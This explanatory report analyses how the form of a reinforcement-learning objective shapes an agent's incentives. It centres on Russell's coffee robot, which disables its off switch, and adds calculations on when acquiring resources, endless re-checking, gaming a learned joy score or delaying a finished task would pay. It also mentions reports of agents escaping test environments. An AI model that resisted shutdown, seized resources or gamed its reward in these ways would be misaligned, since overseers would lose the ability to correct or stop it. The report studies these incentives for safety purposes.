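# How the form of a reinforcement learning objective affects incentives for self-preservation and resource acquisition

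## The dispute and the formal pieces of an objective

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for building programs that make a series of decisions. The program, or agent, takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number that scores the result. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the agent's goal as choosing a way of acting that maximizes the expected sum of those numbers. Engineers may also want the agent to reach a goal with the smallest total penalty, to maximize a sum in which later rewards count for less, or to maximize its average reward over a run with no end.

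Since Stephen Omohundro's 2008 work, writers on AI safety have argued that agents with very different goals would have reason to pursue some of the same subgoals, chiefly staying in operation and gathering resources, because these help with nearly any goal. How far this holds for a particular agent depends partly on the form of its objective. The best-known public dispute over this question concerned the very modest objective of fetching a cup of coffee.

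### The coffee argument

On 26 September 2019, Scientific American published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook. They argued that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection produced it, and that AI systems never went through selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. In their view, intelligence, like horns, does not produce a drive to dominate.

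LeCun posted the piece on Facebook, and several prominent researchers argued about it in the comments. A reader transcribed the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. One commenter, Elliot Olds, raised the standard objection that an AI with the goal of making money on the stock market would resist shutdown, because it couldn't make money once shut down, and would seek power to make more.

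Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, backed this up with a toy decision problem in which an agent earns reward only for fetching coffee. A person has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off that person. The optimal plan for getting the coffee then includes pressing the button. The coffee objective is enough to produce this result, without any programmed hatred or survival instinct. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation". *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Russell co-wrote, had already shown that an agent which takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable its off switch, unless the human holding the switch is perfectly rational. The paper's remedy was to make the agent uncertain about what its reward should be.

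LeCun gave five replies. Two concern physical defence: even a very intelligent machine is open to attack, and a specialized machine could neutralize a rogue one. Two more concern engineering practice. LeCun wrote that only an unbelievably stupid builder would put an open-ended objective into a very powerful machine without safeguard terms, and that any competent builder would keep a way to add terms later. The only reply that bears on the form of the objective is that once the robot has brought the coffee, its drive to preserve itself disappears, and its owner can turn it off.

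This is consistent with Russell's model, which describes the time before the coffee arrives, but it limits where the model applies. The robot has a reason to stay on only while it can still earn reward, so that reason soon ends if it has one cup to deliver and never ends if it is rewarded for every cup. Russell's example does not show which kind of robot people are likely to build.

Zador objected to the word "optimal". He argued that a robot that attacks people runs a considerable risk, because people retaliate and might also build protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robots. A robot so powerful that these risks don't matter would have endless other ways to protect itself, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Zador concluded that the circumstances in which killing humans is the best plan are probably "close to a set of measure 0", or vanishingly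 rare. Russell answered that switching off the human is optimal in the problem as stated, and that changing the problem does not refute the calculation. The forcefield would also produce a robot that nobody could ever switch off, which is one of the outcomes that safety researchers want to avoid.

Russell's argument is logically correct, but Zador had noticed that the toy problem leaves out any downside to pressing the button. Russell's conclusion holds for any chance of a switch-off, "however small", because pressing the button has no significant downside in his problem. If pressing it were dangerous or merely took time, a small enough chance of a switch-off might not be worth removing. The form of the objective determines how much lost time matters.

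The argument in the Facebook thread then turned to whether people can write good objectives at all. Yoshua Bengio, who tried to mediate, thought this was the real disagreement, and suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem where Russell was not. LeCun's position has changed little since. In a post that circulated as *Yann LeCun: We only design machines that minimize costs*, he remarked that costs cannot go below zero, so minimizing them is safe when sensible people are in charge. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him on recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments: "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." Russell could accept that sentence too. LeCun blames the incidents on leaky test environments and poor oversight.

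*Fetch The Coffee!*, a post published a month after the debate, raised a different objection. It argues that Russell's example brings to mind two different machines. One is like a robot vacuum cleaner with a cup holder, whose programmers have specified every detail of the task in advance, and for which "kill a human" is an action with no special meaning. The other is a general servant that understands a request in English. It can work out whose coffee to fetch, how much and how soon, and that a downloaded picture of a cup will not do. On this view, it seems odd that such a servant would get all of this right from general knowledge but misjudge whether a dead bystander spoils the errand. A generally intelligent machine might therefore have some safeguards that nobody had to program. One commenter replied that the problem is the objective programmers fix at the start, because it is extremely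 hard to capture in it everything people care about, however much the machine later learns about coffee.

The post is right that a toy problem cannot settle how a general servant would behave, but the toy problem does isolate the effect of the objective, because its formula fully specifies that objective.

### States, policies and incentives

Russell's toy example is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) writes it as a tuple, (S, A, P, r). "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. Each step may carry a cost instead of a reward, in which case the goal is to keep the number low.

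A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines a terminal state as one where every action leads back to the same state, so the agent can never leave. "Coffee delivered" can be a terminal state, and so can "switched off" if nobody switches the robot on again.

Here, an agent has an "incentive" to take an action if taking it improves the best value attainable under the stated objective. This definition assumes nothing about the agent's psychology. The robot has an incentive to disable its switch if the best policy that disables it scores higher than the best policy that leaves it alone. If the two scores are equal, the robot has no incentive to disable the switch, but it has no incentive to leave it alone either, and it might do one or the other by accident.

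An incentive in this sense is a property of an objective and an environment together, and it does not predict what any trained system will do. LeCun made a version of this point to Russell in 2019, saying that the AI systems of the day optimized an objective during training and then carried out the task without regard to it. Training may also stop well short of the best policy, or never include a switch. Turner and colleagues prove theorems about what is optimal under most reward functions, and they leave extending these results to learned policies for later work.

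Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals give reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. The usual statement of it is Nick Bostrom's, from 2012. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates this statement into two claims. The first, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization, is that certain things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Goal Pursuit does not follow from Goal Realization. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if guaranteed to get away with it, because fairness and other people's welfare also matter.

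This gap closes in an MDP if the agent acts optimally. The reward already includes everything the agent weighs, including any scruples someone wrote in, so the action with the highest expected return is best even after those scruples are counted. Thorstad's objection then bears on whether real systems ever have objectives as bare as one point per cup. Thorstad mainly disputes a much stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which goes far beyond a robot tampering with its own switch.

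### Three criteria

A run of an MDP produces a reward or cost at each step. A criterion is a rule that turns this sequence into a single number for ranking policies. Because runs are random, each criterion takes an expected value, written E, over all possible runs under a policy π.

Total cost to a goal is

J(π) = E[c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ]

where c₁ is the cost of the first step, c₂ the cost of the second, and m the step on which the agent reaches the goal. The number m varies from run to run. The agent looks for the policy that makes J smallest. This is a shortest-path task: if every step costs 1, the total is simply the number of steps on the route. The formula makes sense as it stands only if every run gets to the goal. If somebody may switch the agent off on the way, the designer has to decide separately what total to enter for a run that ends like that.

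The discounted sum is

V(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Each further step into the future multiplies a reward by γ once more. With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later counts for about 35% of what it would count for now. For γ below 1 the sum stays finite even when the run never ends, as long as the rewards themselves stay within bounds.

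The long-run average, or gain, is

g(π) = the limit, as n grows without end, of E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ] / n

which is the reward per step once the run has gone on for so long that its beginning no longer matters. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) treats the discounted return and the long-run average as the canonical objectives for MDPs, and describes the average as the perspective in which "transient effects vanish".

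These criteria can value the same two policies very differently. Suppose one policy receives a reward of 1 on every step, and another receives nothing for fifty steps and then 1 on every step forever. Both have a long-run average of 1, so the delay makes no difference under that criterion. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sum is 10 for the first policy and about 0.05 for the second, so the delay removes nearly all the value. If the goal is instead to start receiving reward, with a penalty of 1 for each step before that, the total penalty is 0 for the first policy and 50 for the second.

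### The coffee robot

The following example uses a version of Russell's robot to illustrate these pieces with numbers. The example and all calculations made with it are original to this report. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy, and they do not describe any real machine.

On each working step, the robot delivers a coffee with probability q = 0.1. With probability p = 0.01, somebody switches it off, which ends the run. The two never happen on the same step, so neither happens with probability 0.89. Besides working, the robot has two special actions.

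The robot can disable the switch. This takes one step, during which the robot delivers nothing and nobody can switch it off, and p is 0 from then on. The action covers anything that puts the switch out of use, including Zador's forcefield, and involves no violence or risk of retaliation. Zador would say that losing only one step of work makes disabling the switch too easy, and for many real cases that is surely true. The small loss gives Russell's argument a favourable test while still requiring the robot to give something up.

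The robot can also acquire a second machine, which takes N steps without deliveries and then doubles q to 0.2. N is left unspecified because the question is how large it can get before the second machine is no longer worth the wait. For this action, p is 0 whether or not the robot acquires the machine, so the switch has no effect and the comparison reflects only the faster deliveries.

| Choice | Time without deliveries | Chance of delivery per step afterwards (q) | Chance of switch-off per step afterwards (p) |
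|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working, switch in place | none | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Disable the switch | 1 step | 0.1 | 0 |
| Keep working, switch ignored | none | 0.1 | 0 |
| Acquire a second machine, switch ignored | N steps | 0.2 | 0 |

The task comes in two versions. In the one-delivery version, which LeCun had in mind, the run ends when the robot delivers the first cup. A designer can write this version as a reward of 1 on delivery or as a penalty of 1 for every step before delivery. In the endless version, each delivery earns a reward of 1 and the robot goes straight back to work, so only switching it off can end the run.

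As long as the robot is working with the switch in place, its situation on step 500 is the same as on step 1. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* notes that under the discounted and average criteria, an agent loses nothing by using a policy that depends only on the current state. The robot therefore only has to decide whether to disable the switch at once or never, and the same goes for the second machine. A deadline would change this, because the number of steps left would also matter.

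### Staying on and getting more done

Disabling the switch changes only p, the chance that the work stops, while a second machine changes only q, the rate at which the work succeeds. A robot in a building with no off switch has nothing to gain by protecting itself, but it may still have reason to acquire a second machine. If no extra equipment could speed up its deliveries, it would have no use for resources, but it could still lose all its future cups if someone switched it off.

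People often treat self-preservation and resource acquisition as a single issue. Olds did so in the comment that started the debate, where resisting shutdown and becoming more powerful both follow from the wish to make money. Russell's reply dealt only with shutdown. His toy problem contains a person, a button and a coffee, and no action in it gets the robot more resources, so even if every step of his argument is correct, it proves nothing about resource acquisition. Turner and colleagues list resisting deactivation and acquiring resources as separate hypotheses and cite different papers for each.

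The two actions also differ in how long they take, which matters because the three criteria treat a long wait very differently. Protecting the switch takes one step here, whereas acquiring the second machine may take hundreds. Real resources can both increase deliveries and protect against shutdown. A spare robot in another building delivers more coffee and also keeps going when somebody turns off the first one, and money can buy both machines and guards. The coffee robot's second machine only increases deliveries, so any reason to acquire it has to come from the extra coffee delivered.

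## Minimizing cost and maximizing reward

LeCun's remark that costs cannot go below zero was a reply to people who fear that a machine built to maximize utility will inevitably diverge. He said that minimizing a cost cannot make anything diverge unless the engineer is very foolish. In engineering, a calculation diverges when its numbers grow without limit instead of settling down, but LeCun's opponents worry about a machine whose behaviour moves ever further from what people want. His remark addresses that worry only if a floor under the cost also limits the behaviour.

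That would be true only if minimizing differed from maximizing, if a floor were enough to restrain the machine, or if the machine reached the floor and had nothing more to gain. The last possibility is by far the best argument for LeCun's view.

### Changing the sign

Suppose a designer replaces every cost c with a reward of −c. For any policy π,

E[(−c₁) + (−c₂) + … + (−cₘ)] = −E[c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ] = −J(π)

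so the policy with the smallest total cost J(π) is also the policy with the largest total reward. The same holds for discounted sums and long-run averages. A robot that pays 1 for every step before the coffee arrives has exactly the same best policy as a robot that earns −1 for every such step. LeCun would presumably agree, since LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, remarks in passing that a cost "is a negative reward".

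"Minimize" and "maximize" probably feel different because people tend to change more than the sign when they switch between them. "Minimize" suggests a penalty that stops when the job is done, and "maximize" suggests more reward for every additional cup. These objectives would still differ if a designer wrote both as costs. Even adding the same constant to every step's reward can matter when a run may end early, because it changes the value of being switched off.

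### A floor at zero

A floor under the cost of each step only stops the total cost from becoming very low. The total can still grow forever in an endless run. For example, if every step costs 1, the total after n steps is n.

A reward with a ceiling has the same property. If the reward r never exceeds some number R, then R − r is a cost that never falls below zero. In the endless version of the coffee robot example, leaving aside the switch, the robot delivers at most one cup per step. The designer can replace the reward of 1 for each cup with a cost of 1 for each step without a cup and 0 for each step with one. The average cost is then 0.9 per step with one machine and 0.8 with two. Although the cost can't fall below zero, the robot has as much reason to acquire the second machine as it had when it was maximizing cups.

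Limiting the total cost as well does not remove the incentive. Suppose the robot has one cup of coffee to deliver and receives a single penalty of 100 if it never arrives, and the designer counts a switched-off run as a failure. With the switch in place, the chance that somebody switches the robot off before it delivers is 0.01/0.11, or about 9.1%, so the expected cost is about 9.1. If the robot disables the switch, the coffee is certain to arrive eventually and the expected cost is 0. The robot therefore has an incentive to disable its switch, even though the total cost always stays between 0 and 100.

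A cost can also level off while the behaviour that lowers it keeps growing. Let the cost be 1/(1 + x), where x is the number of machines an agent owns. One machine brings the cost to 0.5, nine bring it to 0.1 and ninety-nine to 0.01. The cost approaches zero but never reaches it, so another machine always helps. A harmless version of this occurs when engineers train logistic regression, a simple classifier, on examples that a straight line can separate perfectly. The error measure approaches zero only as the classifier's weights grow without limit.

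Language models are a more familiar example of a cost that never reaches zero. The usual training cost falls as the model gives more probability to the word that actually comes next. It would be zero only if the model predicted every word correctly and with certainty, which is impossible with real text. Developers can therefore keep spending on data and computing power to push it a little lower. People decide to spend this money, so the spending does not show that the model has any interest in computers.

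Bounding a score can change which option an agent prefers when outcomes are uncertain. One commenter on LeCun's remark argued that bounds are irrelevant, because a bounded score can always be stretched into an unbounded one without changing which option ranks highest, but this holds only when every option has a certain outcome. Suppose a robot can either deliver ten cups for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of thirty cups and none. If the score is the number of cups, the gamble is better, with an average of 15 against 10. If the score is x/(x + 10) for x cups, which never reaches 1, the certain option scores 0.5 and the gamble averages only 0.375. A bound on the total can therefore make an agent more cautious about long shots, which is useful if a grab for power is a long shot. However, the bounded score still rises with every extra cup, so the agent still has an incentive to get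 more cups when it can do so safely.

### When there is nothing left to gain

On the most favourable reading of LeCun, the cost measures how far the world is from some goal, and is zero once the goal is reached. LeCun (2023) describes the task objective this way in slides for a talk at MIT. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with the technology executive James Manyika, LeCun likewise describes planning as specifying a target state and then working out a series of actions that leads to it.

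If an agent can reach zero cost for certain and stay there, no other policy can do better, because no cost is negative. Extra machines, money or protection against shutdown cannot improve the best attainable value, so the agent has no incentive to seek them. This argument is sound and fits many ordinary errands. It explains why LeCun could say that a coffee-fetching robot's drive to preserve itself disappears once the coffee is on the desk. But the argument applies equally well to a reward maximizer. A robot that earns 1 for its first cup and nothing for any later one also has nothing more to gain after delivering the first.

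An agent that minimizes cost may be indifferent to acquiring a second machine, because the objective favours neither choice if both have zero cost. A small cost for energy use would make the agent prefer not to acquire it, and LeCun's design includes excessive power consumption among the possible costs.

Keeping cost at zero can be much harder than getting it there. A robot that only has to put a cup on a desk can finish its task, but one that has to keep a cup of hot coffee on the desk can't, because coffee cools and people drink it. Even when its cost is zero, the cost will rise again if the robot loses power or somebody turns it off, so the robot still has an incentive to prevent both.

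An extreme case is a machine that minimizes a cost equal to the number of paperclips in existence. This cost cannot go below zero, but to reach zero the machine would have to find and destroy every paperclip, close the factories, and make sure that nobody ever bent a piece of wire into a paperclip again. That would take control over a great many people, most of whom would object to the searches. A machine that maximizes its reward for making one paperclip needs only a short piece of wire. The difference comes from how much of the world the objective covers and how many other people can change the result.

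### Checking a finished task

So far the agent has always known whether its task was finished, because in an MDP it sees the current state. Real machines rely on cameras and records, which can be wrong, and Bostrom built an argument on this in *Superintelligence* (2014). A machine with the goal of making exactly a million paperclips could never be completely sure that it had succeeded, because it might have miscounted or its memories might be false. If nothing but the paperclips matters to it, it always does better by checking again, and by building more equipment to check with, than by stopping. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of the relevant chapter, makes the same argument with ten paperclips. Bostrom calls the result "infrastructure profusion", in which the machine turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense.

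Whether the robot keeps checking forever depends on the cost of each check. Suppose the coffee robot is 99% sure that the coffee arrived, and will incur a penalty of 100 if it stops work when the coffee is missing. Each check costs 0.05. If the coffee is missing, a check has a 90% chance of revealing this, and the robot can then fix the problem at no further cost. If the coffee is there, the check always confirms it.

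The first check lowers the expected penalty by 100 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9, well above the check's cost of 0.05. If it finds nothing, the probability that the coffee is missing falls from 1% to about 0.1%. A second check then lowers the expected penalty by about 0.09, which is still more than its cost. If that check also finds nothing, the probability falls to about 0.01%. A third check would lower the expected penalty by only about 0.009, so the robot should stop.

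| Checks already made, all clear | Chance the coffee is missing | Value of another check | Price of another check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 1 | about 0.1% | about 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 2 | about 0.01% | about 0.009 | 0.05 |

Making the penalty a million times larger only raises the number of checks the robot should make from two to eight, because each clear result reduces the remaining doubt about tenfold. Bostrom's conclusion is correct if checks are free, however. The robot should then never stop checking, because each check removes some of the remaining doubt but never all of it.

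These figures assume that each check is independent. If the robot's camera is faulty, looking a hundred times through the same camera will not reveal the fault. The robot would need a different camera or some other independent source of evidence, so checking could lead it to build new equipment. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that all its current instruments are wrong, a perfect independent test would be worth 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001 to the robot. New equipment would realistically cost more than that, so the robot should do without it.

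A modest penalty on effort therefore largely answers Bostrom's objection, provided that the penalty is part of the objective and covers the right things. A penalty on only the robot's own time would not stop it from phoning its owner in the middle of the night to ask about the coffee. A robot with other orders waiting already has a reason to move on, because every check delays the next cup. The robot with only one cup to deliver has no such reason, so a separate penalty on effort matters more for it, even though its limited goal was supposed to make it safe.

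### Convex and non-convex problems

In the forum post that relayed LeCun's remark to AI safety readers, the author wrote instead that the important divide is between convex and non-convex optimization, and that advanced AI will mostly have to deal with non-convex problems. In a convex problem, a solution that is better than all those near it is the best overall. A non-convex problem can have many solutions that are each better than those near them, and a search may settle on a poor one.

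Convexity affects how hard it is to find the best solution, but it does not determine whether that solution involves taking control of things. The cost 1/(1 + x) from the example above is convex, yet an agent minimizing it always has a reason to acquire more machines. A delivery robot choosing among city streets may face a highly non-convex problem whose best solution is a short route.

Convexity can still affect what an actual system does. Disabling a switch is a yes-or-no choice, and a method that improves a plan through small adjustments might never find it. A method that searches over whole sequences of discrete actions is more likely to find it. LeCun expects to need such search methods for some problems, because small adjustments may not work when actions are discrete or when a slight change in action abruptly changes the cost.

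A better argument from the post's author is that many costs will never reach zero, because desirable outcomes compete with one another or resources run short. An agent whose cost stays above zero can still gain from more resources, whether its designer calls the objective a cost or a utility. This is the satiation argument in reverse, and it does not depend on convexity.

### LeCun's cost module

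LeCun's 2022 position paper describes a possible design for this kind of machine in much more detail, though he acknowledges that much remains to be worked out. In the design, a perception module estimates the state of the world, and a world model predicts what would happen after various actions. A cost module then gives each predicted state s a single number, called its energy, which measures the agent's "discomfort".

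The energy has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, a weighted sum of fixed terms for things like pain, hunger or low battery. TC is the critic, a trained component that predicts future intrinsic costs. To plan, the agent proposes a sequence of actions, predicts the resulting states, adds up their energies and looks for a sequence with a lower total. It takes the first action or first few, observes the result and plans again. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights so that the agent can focus on different tasks.

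Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, explain that this differs from ordinary reinforcement learning because the cost function is known in advance, so the agent can work out the cost of a plan without trying it in the real world. That could make the agent cheaper to train and let it avoid some dangerous experiments. But knowing the cost function in advance doesn't change which plan has the lowest cost, so the agent's incentives stay the same.

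The design also lacks the two features that made LeCun's case about costs attractive, a floor at zero and a natural finishing point. The cost can fall below zero because LeCun allows pleasure to have "low or negative" energy. There is no natural finishing point because the agent's ultimate goal is to minimize its intrinsic cost "over the long run". Even if the configurator gives the robot a task that ends, such as delivering cups, the hunger term still applies because the battery will need charging again.

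In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the hunger, pain and curiosity in the intrinsic cost would each give the machine a reason to escape human control. If people might decline to recharge it, the machine would benefit from persuading them to do so, or better, from securing a power supply it could use without permission. The same reasoning applies if people might hurt it or fail to give it interesting things to do.

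The argument about hunger weakens as the robot becomes more certain of its next charge, because a robot with a reliable charging point has little to gain from seizing another. Curiosity is harder to satisfy, because an experience stops being new once the agent has had it. A designer could leave curiosity out, but Byrnes thinks the machine may not work without it, and that useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create similar problems.

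LeCun's paper also proposes costs that would make the machine sociable and kind, such as one that falls when it perceives joy in people nearby. Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to write such a term. One could train a neural network on video frames that people have labeled by how happy the humans in them look, and make the network part of the intrinsic cost. But the machine might then get an excellent score by keeping people on a morphine drip, or by making films with odd textures that fool the network. Byrnes admits that these are guesses about a proposal LeCun describes in a few phrases. Still, a planner that searches widely for low-cost outcomes will tend to find any mistakes in the cost, and a floor at zero does not correct them. Byrnes thinks the design's safety depends on solving this problem, but he does not consider the design hopeless.

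The paper is also in some tension with what LeCun wrote to Russell in 2019, that a competent builder would keep a way to add safeguard terms later. In the paper, the intrinsic cost must be immutable to both learning and "external modifications", so that the machine cannot drift into bad behaviour. Perhaps LeCun would still let the builder change it. If not, a mistake in the original terms would be permanent.

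LeCun's more recent case for safety relies mainly on guardrails. In August 2025, replying to Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to give AI something like maternal instincts, he called for systems that can act only to achieve the goals people give them, within strict limits. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that these limits include subservience to humans, empathy and many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he thinks such systems will be safe by construction, much as careful engineering and regulation make aeroplanes safe.

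How well a guardrail works depends on how it enters the objective. If it is one term in a weighted sum, as in the 2022 cost module, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. With a failure penalty of 100, the coffee robot has an expected cost of 9.1 if it leaves its switch alone. An extra charge of 5 for disabling the switch would not deter it, but a charge of 10 would. If someone later decides that the coffee is very important and raises the failure penalty to 1,000, the expected cost of leaving the switch alone rises to about 91, and the charge of 10 no longer deters the robot. In LeCun's design, the configurator sets these weights, and he calls it "the most mysterious" part of the proposal.

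No reward can outweigh a rule that removes the action altogether. Such a rule would suit LeCun's 2025 wording better, since he speaks of limiting what the systems can do. But it is difficult to recognize every action that amounts to disabling the switch, including Zador's forcefield.

In a lecture, LeCun said that almost no current AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this might be dangerous (Brown University, 2026). He is surely right that a robot should be able to predict what its arm will hit. But the same ability would let a coffee-delivery robot work out that being switched off would stop its deliveries, so better prediction makes the choice of objective matter more. LeCun remains confident that people will handle this. He told Manyika that "we will still be their boss" even when AI systems are better than humans at solving problems.

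## The value assigned to being switched off

Adding a constant to a reward can change which policy is best if the constant stops applying once somebody switches the agent off. Negating the reward and minimizing it does not change the best policy. An objective's off-value is the total future reward it assigns to being switched off. In most objectives the off-value is zero, usually because the designers did not consider it.

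### Adding a constant

Suppose a designer adds a constant k to the reward for every step of an endless run, including the steps the agent spends switched off. With discounting, the value of every policy changes by

k + γk + γ²k + … = k/(1 − γ)

so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the designer adds k only while the agent is on, a policy that keeps the agent running longer collects more of it, and the ranking can change.

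In the endless version of the coffee robot, with γ = 0.99, a robot that leaves the switch in place earns 0.1 per step on average and has a 0.99 chance of still being on at the next step. Its value is V = 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, so V = 0.1/0.0199, or about 5.03. If it disables the switch, it earns nothing for one step and then 0.1 per step forever, which is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so it has a clear incentive to disable the switch.

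Now let the designer subtract 1 per step, first everywhere and then only while the robot is on.

| Reward | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cup | 5.03 | 9.90 |
| 1 per cup, minus 1 on every step, on or off | −94.97 | −90.10 |
| 1 per cup, minus 1 on every step while on | −45.23 | −90.10 |

Subtracting 1 from every reward, whether the robot is on or off, lowers both scores by 100 and leaves the gap between them at 4.87. If the penalty applies only while the robot is on, leaving the switch alone scores about 45 higher than disabling it. Disabling the switch scores −90.10 in both cases, because a robot that nobody can switch off always receives the penalty.

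A much smaller penalty removes the incentive. The two policies are equally good when the penalty for running is about 0.098 per step, slightly less than the robot's reward of 0.1 per step of work. Above 0.1, the penalty exceeds the reward for each step of work, and the robot would do best to switch itself off if it could.

### Death as missing probability

The fullest theoretical treatment of this effect concerns AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI weighs every computable environment that might be producing its observations and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could carry out this calculation, so nobody can build AIXI. Some of the programs it considers stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. As a result, its probabilities for the next observation may add up to less than 1. For example, it might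 give the only two possible observations probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, leaving 0.1 unassigned.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's chance of dying, because an agent that receives no observation cannot choose another action. They prove (Theorem 5) that every policy has the same value in such an environment as in one where the agent enters a permanent state with a reward of zero. The values are equal because the permanent state only adds zeros to the sum of rewards. AIXI therefore has an off-value of zero, even though its definition does not include this number.

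Two further theorems describe an agent that knows its environment and always has at least one action whose value is not zero. An action that brings certain, immediate death has a value of zero. If rewards are never negative, some other action must be worth more, so the agent avoids the fatal one (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, every action that keeps the agent alive is worth less than zero, so it takes the fatal one (Theorem 8). Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] changes death from the worst outcome to the best. Martin and colleagues conclude that the reward range controls whether the agent tries to preserve itself.

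These theorems don't cover rewards of mixed sign or actions that carry only some risk of death. The coffee robot example has both once running carries a charge, so its break-even charge needed a separate calculation.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, so nobody would have to specify a danger level in advance. They admit that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. Like any agent built to want shutdown, it might provoke people into switching it off.

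Learning also changes the agent's estimate of the risk. AIXI only observes histories in which it survived, so it becomes more and more confident that its present course is safe, whatever the true risk. If the coffee robot came to believe that p was zero, it would leave the switch alone, because it would value doing so at 10 and disabling the switch at 9.9. This false confidence needn't extend to actions the agent has never tried. In the paper's example, AIXI never jumps off a cliff, so it may go on believing that jumping would kill it.

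### Ignorance instead of death

Hutter has since questioned the death interpretation. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops making predictions may just be a poor predictor. They propose treating the missing probability as total ignorance about what happens next, and they calculate values with the Choquet integral, which in this setting amounts to assuming the worst possible continuation.

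Their "perilous" environment shows what the death interpretation does. On each step the agent chooses action 1, which pays 1, or action 2, which pays 2 but has a one-in-two chance of ending the run before the payment arrives. The discount weights are 1/2 for the first step, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on. An agent that always chooses action 1 gets

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

An agent that always chooses action 2 receives the first payment with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4 and so on, so it gets

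2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2/3

The safe policy has the higher value only because steps after the end of the run give no reward. If each of those steps gave a reward of w, the risky policy would be worth 2/3 + 2w/3, which is more than the safe policy is worth when w is greater than 1/2.

Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet integral gives the risky policy a value above 2/3. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 on every later step. Setting w to 1 gives the risky policy a value of 4/3, so the agent prefers it. The pessimistic calculation thus makes the agent more willing to take the risk, because it replaces death with the worst continuation.

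If the lowest possible reward is zero, the two interpretations give the same values. They differ most when all rewards are negative, because the worst continuation is then negative too and the agent can no longer avoid negative reward through a gap in the predictions. Shifting the whole reward range also shifts the value of the worst continuation, so the ranking of policies no longer depends on the range's position. Wyeth and Hutter concede that treating the gap as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

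The dispute is over how to interpret a gap in AIXI's predictions. A robot with a real off switch can stop running, and its designer has to give that outcome some value.

### How software sets the value to zero

In practice, a line of code often makes the decision. Many learning programs estimate how much reward will follow each action, and after each step they move the estimate toward a target. *ReBound* (2026), which is about training cars to drive, gives the standard target as

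y = r + γ(1 − c) × (best estimated value of the next state)

where r is the reward just received and c is 1 if the car has collided and 0 otherwise. After a collision, the second term disappears and the target is just r. The program therefore learns as if every later reward were zero, exactly as in Theorem 5.

Assigning a value of zero to being switched off does no harm if the designer chose the rewards with that zero in mind. It causes more trouble when another program generates the rewards, because whether they are positive or negative may then be an unintended result of the formula.

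### Reward bias in imitation learning

The clearest early evidence comes from adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that each step came from the expert, and the agent's reward rises with D. Two common formulas for this reward differ in sign: −log(1 − D) is always positive, and log D is always negative.

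*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that they are not. In its smallest example, the expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal, which ends the run. With the positive formula and a fully trained discriminator, the reward is about 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the last and roughly zero for stepping back. With γ = 0.99, copying the expert gives a total discounted reward of about 0.77, while going back once and repeating the first move before finishing gives about 1.06. An agent that maximizes this reward will therefore put off finishing, even though it was trained only to imitate an expert that went straight to the goal.

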